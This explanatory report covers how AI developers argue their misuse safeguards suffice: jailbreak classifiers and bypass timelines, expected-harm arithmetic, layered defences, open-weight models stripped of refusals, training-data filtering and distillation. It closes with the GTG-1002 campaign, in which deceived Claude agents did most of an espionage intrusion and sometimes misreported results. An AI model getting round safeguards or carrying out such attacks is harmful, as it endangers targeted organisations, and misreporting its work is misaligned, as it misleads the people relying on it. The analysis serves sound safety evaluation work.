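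Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic adds that answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". FAR.AI's fixed attacks also failed against Fable a few weeks later.

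Anthropic reported that the new classifier, introduced as the repair, wrongly blocked routine coding and debugging more often. The attack closely resembled ordinary defensive work, so there may have been little difference for the classifier to learn.

Customers were in no danger from the bypass during those 18 days because Fable was offline. Normally a developer leaves the model running, so attackers can use the jailbreak both before the developer learns of it and while the developer prepares a new classifier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around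 the clock.

These channels help only if somebody outside the company finds the fault and reports it. According to the blogger's commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had taken eleven months to notice. The gap affected its assessment of chemical and biological risk. If a fault goes unnoticed for eleven months and then takes 18 days to repair, the repair accounts for only about 5% of the time that attackers could have used it, so faster retraining would make almost no difference.

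## How could a developer show that its safeguards are enough?

A model could still be dangerous even if testers attack its filter for 3,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. If a few answers give an attacker most of what he needs, a jailbreak that works only a few times is enough. If thousands of people are trying, one of them may succeed where the testers failed. And if the developer takes months to notice a jailbreak, even a rare one can do a lot of harm. Conversely, a filter that experts beat in a day may be good enough for a model whose help is of little use to attackers.

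To conclude that the risk is low, a developer needs a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model and how. It also needs to know how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards, how much uplift the model gives after a bypass, and how quickly the developer can detect and repair one. A safety case puts all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two forms of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model can't give dangerous help. Once the model can, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low.

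### Anthropic's seven criteria

Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 could give dangerous help, so in May 2025 it based its argument for safety on its safeguards. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard required measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability in question, and set seven criteria for showing this.

| Criterion | What Anthropic offered | What rests on judgement |
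|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling: map the ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model | Consultations with biosecurity specialists | Nearly all of it, and the details are secret |
| Defence in depth: build layers that catch what earlier ones miss | Refusal training, classifiers, later monitoring, a bounty programme | How often the layers fail together |
| Red-teaming: show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help | Human tests of earlier filters; automated tests and bounty hunting on newer ones | What counts as "highly unlikely" |
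| Rapid remediation: find and fix bypasses before they add meaningfully to the danger | An experiment in retraining the filter | How soon the company would notice |
| Monitoring: decide in advance what evidence would show that risk is acceptable | A list of things to watch, reviewed at least yearly | When a change is bad enough to act on |
| Trusted users: give equal assurance where filters are off | Vetting, monitoring and a watch for leaked keys | Whether these really are equal to a filter |
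| Third-party environments: meet the other criteria on partners' computers too | A short public summary and internal documents | Outsiders can't tell |

The criteria for red-teaming and repair have the most evidence. In the public demonstration of an earlier filter, each of the four people who answered all eight questions needed at least an estimated 33 hours. Anthropic then replayed old attacks by bounty hunters against the filter it planned to release, which blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for a predecessor that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. This is good evidence that the new filter resisted known attacks at least as well as its predecessor, but weaker evidence of how it would perform against attacks designed specifically for it. For repair, the company retrained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks and cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%.

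Anthropic also tested how much help people could get from a protected model by using one jailbreak. It asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to spend up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks reduce a model's abilities as much.

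The most important judgement was how to interpret the standard. Anthropic said that nobody could quantify the risk from real-world statistics, and interpreted "robust" as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. It rejected stricter interpretations, such as guarding against every path, as disproportionate. That choice is defensible for a company that wants a usable product, but a developer that chooses how to interpret its own standard is much more likely to meet it. Anthropic reported that its classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch, although the threshold also concerned chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

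Anthropic made one numerical forecast, that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day out of every five to ten, or less. It gave no calculation. At that rate, an attacker would have a working jailbreak on 9 to 18 days of a 90-day project. He could save his questions for those days, unless the work kept running into problems that needed immediate answers. Anthropic thinks novices need that kind of continuing advice, but says it can't be confident that a short burst of help wouldn't be enough.

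The company considered six other routes and judged each unlikely:

- an attacker finds a private universal jailbreak himself
- he buys or is given one
- he exploits a trusted user's exemption
- he steals the weights
- he uses a model that somebody else has stolen
- he learns enough from questions that look harmless

Anthropic supports these judgements with reasons rather than measurements. For example, it points out that someone selling a jailbreak on the black market would have to find it well before the bounty hunters did and keep it among buyers who wouldn't report it.

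### A more explicit argument

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a more general procedure. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then lists the safeguards it plans to use. It gathers evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting some of that evidence or checking it, and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it explains in writing why all this is enough, shows the explanation to outsiders for criticism and, ideally, publishes a redacted version. Anthropic's report follows much of this pattern.

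Under this procedure, the developer must still decide how many hours of resistance are enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* acknowledges this gap and presents one way to fill it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that has to show its model adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm, measured, for instance, in deaths per year.

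The developer first asks specialists to write requests that represent what a weapon-maker would need to know. Red-teamers then try to get answers to these requests, in any order, and the developer records how many answers each person gets for the hours they spend. The red-teamers stand in for novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They should be more skilled than those novices, earn large rewards for success, and own no shares in the company. They may use any jailbreak that a novice could find online or buy.

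Banning a tester's account would interrupt the testing, so the developer lets testers continue and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open another account.

The next step turns those hours into a change in the attacker's chance of success. Specialists estimate how that chance grows with the time he puts in, both with no model and with an unprotected one. The safeguards then delay his progress:

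p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many he can use per day, and E(r) is the time he spends getting past the safeguards. The functions p_post and p_pre give his chance of success after a given time, with and without safeguards. In the formula, safeguards delay when he reaches a given chance of success.

For example, if a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day, the project takes 20 days with an unprotected model. Bypassing the safeguards adds little time if it takes 3 hours, but adds 37.5 days if it takes 300 hours at eight hours a day. Someone with six weeks for the project would then have only four and a half days left to use the model, and might do better without it.

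To get the expected yearly harm, Clymer and colleagues average the chance of success over everyone who tries:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The developer calculates R for the protected model and subtracts the R of a world without the model. The difference is the harm the model adds.

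This calculation assumes that the safeguards keep working as they did in the tests, so Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure. In their example, a universal jailbreak appears and the developer can't fix it. The risk takes three months to cross the limit because novices need time to benefit from the jailbreak. A developer that commits to repairing the filter or restricting access within one month would act in time. Both periods are illustrative. A month would be far too long if an attacker could do great harm after a few days of help. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

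Much of this case also depends on judgement. "Expert assessment" is the stated evidence that the test requests are representative, the model's assumptions are cautious and its inputs are reasonable. The case also assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. A thief with the weights could remove them, so a developer would need a separate argument about the security of its weights.

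### From hours of effort to expected harm

A simpler version of the calculation shows which inputs matter most:

added yearly harm = people who try × rise in each one's chance of success × damage per success

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to build a weapon, and each success kills 10,000 people. Each person has a 0.01% chance of succeeding without the model and a 0.11% chance with an unprotected model. The rise is 0.1 percentage points, so the unprotected model adds 100 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year.

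The next case adds a filter. It assumes that people differ in patience, and that the share willing to spend at least h hours on a bypass is e^(−h/50), for an average of 50 hours. Those who give up carry on without the model, and those who get through receive its full help. About 94% would spend 3 hours, but only 0.25% would spend 300.

| Invented situation | Average rise in chance of success | Added deaths per year |
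|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.1 percentage points | 1,000 |
| Each person needs 3 hours to find a bypass | 0.094 | 942 |
| Each person needs 300 hours | 0.00025 | 2.5 |
| A 300-hour bypass becomes public and works for 30 days | 0.0084 | 84 |
| A 300-hour bypass becomes public and works all year | 0.1 | 1,000 |

A filter that takes 3 hours to beat barely reduces the added risk here, while one that takes 300 hours removes almost all of it. But that protection disappears once one person spends the 300 hours and posts the method online, because everyone else can then beat the filter immediately. If the method stays public for a month, that month accounts for about 97% of the year's added deaths. If the developer blocked the method within a day, the year's total would be about 5 added deaths instead of 84.

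The 30-day figure is based on the assumption that a month of help is worth a twelfth of a year's. This overstates the harm if novices need many months of advice, and understates it if they can get everything they need in a week. Clymer and colleagues' simulation also leaves out people who might try only because of the publicity. But if the jailbreak damaged the model so badly that only a tenth of the uplift remained, the 84 deaths would fall to about 8.

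Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025 to explain why its security standard did not need to cover sophisticated insiders. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause that. A jailbreak may be more likely, but if a thief published the weights, the result would be the situation in the last row of the table, which no repair could end.

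### Do several weak layers add up to a strong one?

Developers often answer doubts about any one safeguard by pointing to the others. In its October 2024 plan for ASL-3, Anthropic described four layers: access controls, classifiers that run during the conversation, slower monitoring afterwards, and procedures for detecting and fixing jailbreaks. Anthropic intended each layer to catch misuse that the earlier ones missed.

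The arithmetic looks very favourable. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, or one attack in a thousand. But the correct formula uses conditional probabilities:

P(all three fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B failed)

An attack that fools one classifier has probably disguised its subject well, so it is more likely to fool the next. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks when tested alone. If their failures were independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. If the second and third layers instead each miss half of the attacks that reach them, the total is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, or 25 times as many. If all three layers miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through.

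There are good reasons to expect such overlap. In the design by Clymer and colleagues, the company bans users who make suspicious requests, so someone who disguises their requests well enough can avoid a ban. The company also relies partly on the output classifier to find new jailbreaks to patch. One successful disguise can therefore defeat the filter, the ban and part of the patching process. If the company leaves a threat out of its threat model, that threat could also get past every classifier trained using that threat model. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against kinds of weapon it didn't focus on.

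Layers that work in different ways, such as Anthropic's probe and larger classifier, should be less likely to miss the same attacks. A bounty hunter can report a jailbreak that no classifier noticed, and an identity check doesn't depend on how cleverly someone words a prompt. These gains are real but hard to quantify.

A developer can estimate how often its layers of safeguards would fail together by having testers attack them all at once, or by collecting attacks that beat one layer and trying them on the next. Clymer and colleagues test most of their safeguards together for this purpose and separate only those that would get in the testers' way. The public version of Anthropic's 2025 case describes the layers but gives no estimate of how often they would fail together.

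### Unknown attackers

Nobody knows how many people would try to build a weapon with a model's help, or how skilled and patient they would be. Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain calculation is generally better than none, and that a developer can choose cautious values. They admit that too much caution would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

A developer that only wants to compare two filters doesn't need to know the number of attackers or the damage, because both are the same for both filters and cancel out. In the invented example, ten times as many attackers means ten times as many deaths with either filter, so the 300-hour filter is about 380 times as good as the 3-hour one whether 10 people try or 10,000.

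Uncertainty about attackers' patience doesn't cancel out when two filters are compared. If attackers would spend 200 hours on average instead of 50, the 300-hour filter would allow 223 deaths a year instead of 2.5, only about four times fewer than the 3-hour filter. Red-teaming can't supply this average because it measures how long a bypass takes, not how long a real attacker would keep trying. The calculation is useful for finding weak points and choosing between safeguards, but a developer shouldn't present its output as a reliable forecast of deaths.

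### Who checks the developer?

A company that profits from releasing a model also chooses the threat model, interprets the test results and decides whether they are good enough. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic has dropped the seven criteria and aims instead for a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This looser standard gives it room to adapt as attacks change, but makes it harder for an outsider to point to a criterion it has failed.

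Outside testing can provide part of the evidence. British and American government testers, who don't depend on sales of the model, have attacked Anthropic's filters. But their tests mostly show how much effort a bypass takes, which is only one part of the argument. If a tester reports that a jailbreak took seven hours, the developer still has to show that seven hours is enough.

Published risk reports let others examine more of the reasoning. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months, covering the threats it considers, the safeguards in place and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must note every redaction and share the full version with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. These employees know the systems well, but many may gain from the company's success.

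Anthropic's policy sets stricter conditions for outside reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions. An outside review could test judgements that red-teaming does not, such as whether the company has chosen the right threats to guard against.

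Anthropic is automatically required to hold such a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research to a very high degree. A model that could help novices make biological weapons doesn't trigger this requirement, however much of the report is redacted, so a review would happen only if the Trust requested one or Anthropic chose to hold one. About once a year, a third party separately checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its safeguards are adequate.

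Audits required by law could close that gap, because a developer couldn't decide to skip them. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and which cases are adequate, possibly through national regulation. California's law, by contrast, only holds developers to their own promises. An auditor with legal powers would still face the same shortage of facts about attackers, and would need access to the threat models that companies keep secret for good reason. But the auditor would have no product launch at stake, so it could more easily reject an assumption that is convenient for the developer.

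## What do safeguards achieve when similar models are available without them?

In their calculation, Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm that people would do without the developer's model, which depends on what other models are available. If an attacker can download a model that helps him nearly as much, a filter on the hosted one prevents little harm, however well it performs in red-teaming.

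An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, including Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. OpenAI released two in August 2025 under the name gpt-oss.

### Why hosted safeguards don't follow the weights

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can publish a filter with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off. Trusted access fails too, because users don't need an account that the developer could refuse or close. The developer also can't withdraw the model. When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to an earlier version. It can't do that with its larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

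Further training can remove an open model's refusals, as it can a stolen model's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or the motive to do this, and that the concern is the few who are highly motivated. Even they may not need the skill, since people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable the safeguards, by Casper and colleagues' count.

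Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including five specially hardened ones, against nine kinds of tampering. For each model, they looked for the version that complied most with harmful requests while losing no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model, including the five hardened ones, reached at least 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how willing, specific and convincing the answers are. Most of the models were small, however, and a convincing answer can still be wrong.

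Outside testers also tend to find such defences weaker than their inventors claimed. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often reported resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers found that the best defences lasted only several hundred.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into one general index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the lag of any one model is approximate.

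More direct measurements exist for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and simulated networks to attack from beginning to end. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a later result for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's own cyber index.

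| Test | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general measure, October 2025 | Average of the best | About 3 months |
| Epoch's general measure, May 2026 | Average of the best | 4 months |
| AISI's cyber tests, most of 2025 | Leading models | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
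| AISI's 32-step network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI's 32-step network, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, which slightly understates V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model for cyber even when it came out. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has fewer networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. AISI also didn't try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

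AISI concluded that the cyber gap had narrowed since 2025. Epoch's October figure makes it doubtful that the narrowing has continued, though the two groups use different tests.

Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability, because closed models sometimes improve suddenly. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it has recorded, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on developing exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing and beat GLM-5.2, but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

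Price is no obstacle to using these models. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

### What is a delay of months worth?

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In cybersecurity, defenders can use each new closed model to find and fix flaws, so fewer remain by the time an open model can find them.

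Whether this works depends on how quickly defenders move. If the lag is five months, a company that installs fixes within a month is well ahead of the attackers, but a hospital that takes a year is not. Even a short delay can give attackers enough time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that, for six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A published fix can show an attacker where to look, which may be why a model half a year behind the frontier was good enough. Stronger filters on closed models would not have prevented this, but delivering fixes sooner after publishing them would help.

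For a known biological weapon, the delay gives a one-time benefit. A virus stays just as dangerous when newer models appear, so once an open model gives a novice all the help he can use, filters on other models no longer protect against that attack. In the invented example where an unprotected model adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, a four-month delay averts about 330 deaths, which is well worth having. The protection lasts only if people use the time to strengthen something else, such as the screening of orders for dangerous materials, but four months is very short for developing a vaccine.

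The delay before open models catch up may already have ended for models like Claude Opus 4, which prompted ASL-3. Opus 4 scores 143.4 on Epoch's index, and an open Qwen model that Alibaba released two months later scores 145.8. The comparison is only suggestive because the margins of error overlap, the index doesn't measure help with weapons, and Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold for ASL-3. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other fields.

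### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so more training can bring it out. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data to try to keep the model from learning it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered models, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In a second version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the last phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

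The researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions on fairly harmless biology related to weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their performance in unrelated subjects did not drop.

Next, the researchers tried to teach the models what they had missed by training them further on relevant scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after the original training. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

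O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is a modest barrier in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run one could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The researchers who made the question set and the texts behind it spent more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. The difficulty of getting such data would stop many novices but probably not a state.

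A larger weakness is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web might make up for much of what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may need the model to explain the passage and work out why an experiment failed. Another defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, stopped the model from using the passages. But no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text.

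The method also seems to work for specialised scientific knowledge but to fail for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method works for cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

#### Larger models and stronger methods

Two studies from 2026 suggest that filtering training data could work better in larger models. Both used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and parts of words instead of whole documents, which spared more of the useful text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent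 was about 1/30. These figures measure how little medicine the models learned, not how much effort an attacker would need to put it back.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how hard it was to teach models medical knowledge that had been filtered out of their training data. They removed medical documents and also used some of them as negative examples, taking one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how much medical text each model needed to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

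| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and negative training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows quickly with model size, which is promising, but all these models are tiny by current standards. Glarou and Jaggi trained the largest on about 20 tokens per parameter, or some 20 billion tokens in all. An attacker could undo the protection with about one ten-thousandth as much text, which is also a small amount in absolute terms.

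The two studies measured different things, which may explain why filtering alone failed here after 100,000 tokens but held up against 300 million in the earlier study. A model might learn to predict the wording of medical articles long before it knows the facts needed to answer hard questions. Glarou and Jaggi found some support for this, since their suppressed models still did worse on medical questions after they had caught up at predicting medical text. Anyone who wants to rely on filtering should therefore test whether a retrained model can help with the dangerous task itself, which neither study did.

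Developers of specialised biology models already depend on data filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the preferred safeguard for such models and notes that nobody had tested how well it resists tampering.

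### OpenAI's worst-case tests

A developer can't recall an open model, so before release it needs to know what malicious users could do with the model. Finding out requires testing a version without refusal training, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The researchers used further training to remove nearly all of the model's refusals, with little effect on its other abilities. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges.

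The biology version of gpt-oss improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused requests. It beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. The cyber version improved little and scored below o3 on every test. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal advisory group concluded that neither version reached the "High" level. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss.

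These are a developer's results for its own product, but the method is much more demanding than counting refusals. However, Wallace and colleagues had a small and incomplete set of training problems, and they didn't try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't give the rival open models the same hostile training. The comparison therefore underestimates what those models could do, and gpt-oss probably added even less to what was available than it suggests.

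OpenAI filtered out about half of several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. This doesn't contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove every relevant document, because a model trained on half of the articles on a subject can still learn most of what they have in common.

Comparing a new model only with existing ones can understate the risk. If every developer releases a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, but after ten releases the total increase may be large. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. As a precaution, Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages. The developer first hosts the model and watches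 how people use it, then decides whether to release the weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company can copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the company sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Weight security doesn't prevent this. If the company then publishes its own model, the original developer's filters and bans no longer apply to the copied abilities.

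Anthropic and OpenAI alleged in 2026 that others had distilled their models on a large scale. Outsiders can't easily check such claims, because the accuser holds the account records. A resemblance between two models is weak evidence of distillation, since people post chatbots' answers online and later models learn from them.

A distilled model may be weaker in some areas than others. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on cyber exploits. One possible reason is that a student model learns only from its teacher's outputs, so if filters stop the teacher from writing exploits, the student gets no examples of them. Rathi and Radford describe supporting work by Lee and colleagues, who trained new models on the outputs of a model that had learned to suppress a subject. The new models performed about as poorly on that subject as models that had never been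 trained on it. An output filter may therefore also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to other models, although a student with strong general skills could learn the missing subject elsewhere.

The identity checks, usage limits and account monitoring that developers use against other misuse can also hinder distillation. They are harder to apply here, because each question may be harmless on its own and the purpose shows only in the overall pattern. A copier can also spread the questions over many accounts. Developers can withhold the model's detailed reasoning, which gives the copier less to learn from but also makes the answers harder for honest users to check.

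### The case for open release

Some benefits of open models come from the same features that make them hard to control. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone. A business can adapt one and rely on it for years, because no supplier can change or withdraw it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires access to weights. Casper and colleagues add that open models keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies.

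Open models also help defenders whom the developers of closed models haven't approved. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

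Epoch's Firefox result supports Papadatos's point about speed. But defenders wouldn't necessarily be better off without open models, since a model that helps attackers could also help a small software project find its flaws first. The balance looks worse in biology, because defenders can't patch people's bodies the way they patch software. It makes sense to judge each release by what the model can do, and most open models are far from capable enough to pose either danger.

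### Does the weakest provider cancel everyone else's care?

Some argue that attackers need only one model that will help them, so a company that spends heavily on filters merely sends them to a competitor that doesn't. The usual reply is that the competitor matters only if its model is equally capable.

In the safety calculation's invented figures, the strongest model raises each attacker's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.11%, adding 1,000 deaths a year. A perfect filter on that model averts all of these deaths if no other model helps attackers, 400 if a freely available model already raises the chance to 0.07%, and none if the free model is as good as the filtered one. A provider with weaker safeguards therefore reduces the value of everyone else's safeguards by as much as its own model helps attackers.

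Models with weak safeguards have not always been behind in general ability. In July 2026, FAR.AI found many working jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, it scored 156.6 on Epoch AI's general index, slightly above the 155.3 of Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month.

A company that hosts its model can repair a weak filter and close accounts, and a regulator can require it to. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, people can keep using the model for help with misuse, and later releases can only add to the help available. Rules have been slow to reflect this difference. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks does not so far appear to cover open models.

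Hosted filters should change as open models improve. Blocking a request that any open model will answer inconveniences honest users and stops only attackers who don't know about open models or won't make the effort to use one. Developers gain more by focusing filters on what their own models can do that open models can't yet, and they need to keep measuring that gap.

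## Which safeguards still hold when the model does the work itself?

Developers designed their filters and account checks for models that advise a person. The leading models of late 2026 can also act as agents, meaning they run programs, use websites and work towards a goal for many hours.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra had to break into a widely used browser. Specialists supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

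The case for the older safeguards depended on the assumption that a model could not carry out a harmful project by itself and would not try to. The strongest models can now do much of the work of a cyberattack, and some incidents in 2026 cast doubt on whether a model will always stay within its instructions.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which people had directed its model Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

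Human operators chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve an attack, authorise the use of stolen passwords or decide which data to take. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

The operators lied about who they were, and each task they gave Claude looked like legitimate security work. Anthropic's monitoring eventually caught the campaign because the activity went on for so long, but by then the group had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the full extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them.

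Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers down. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results.

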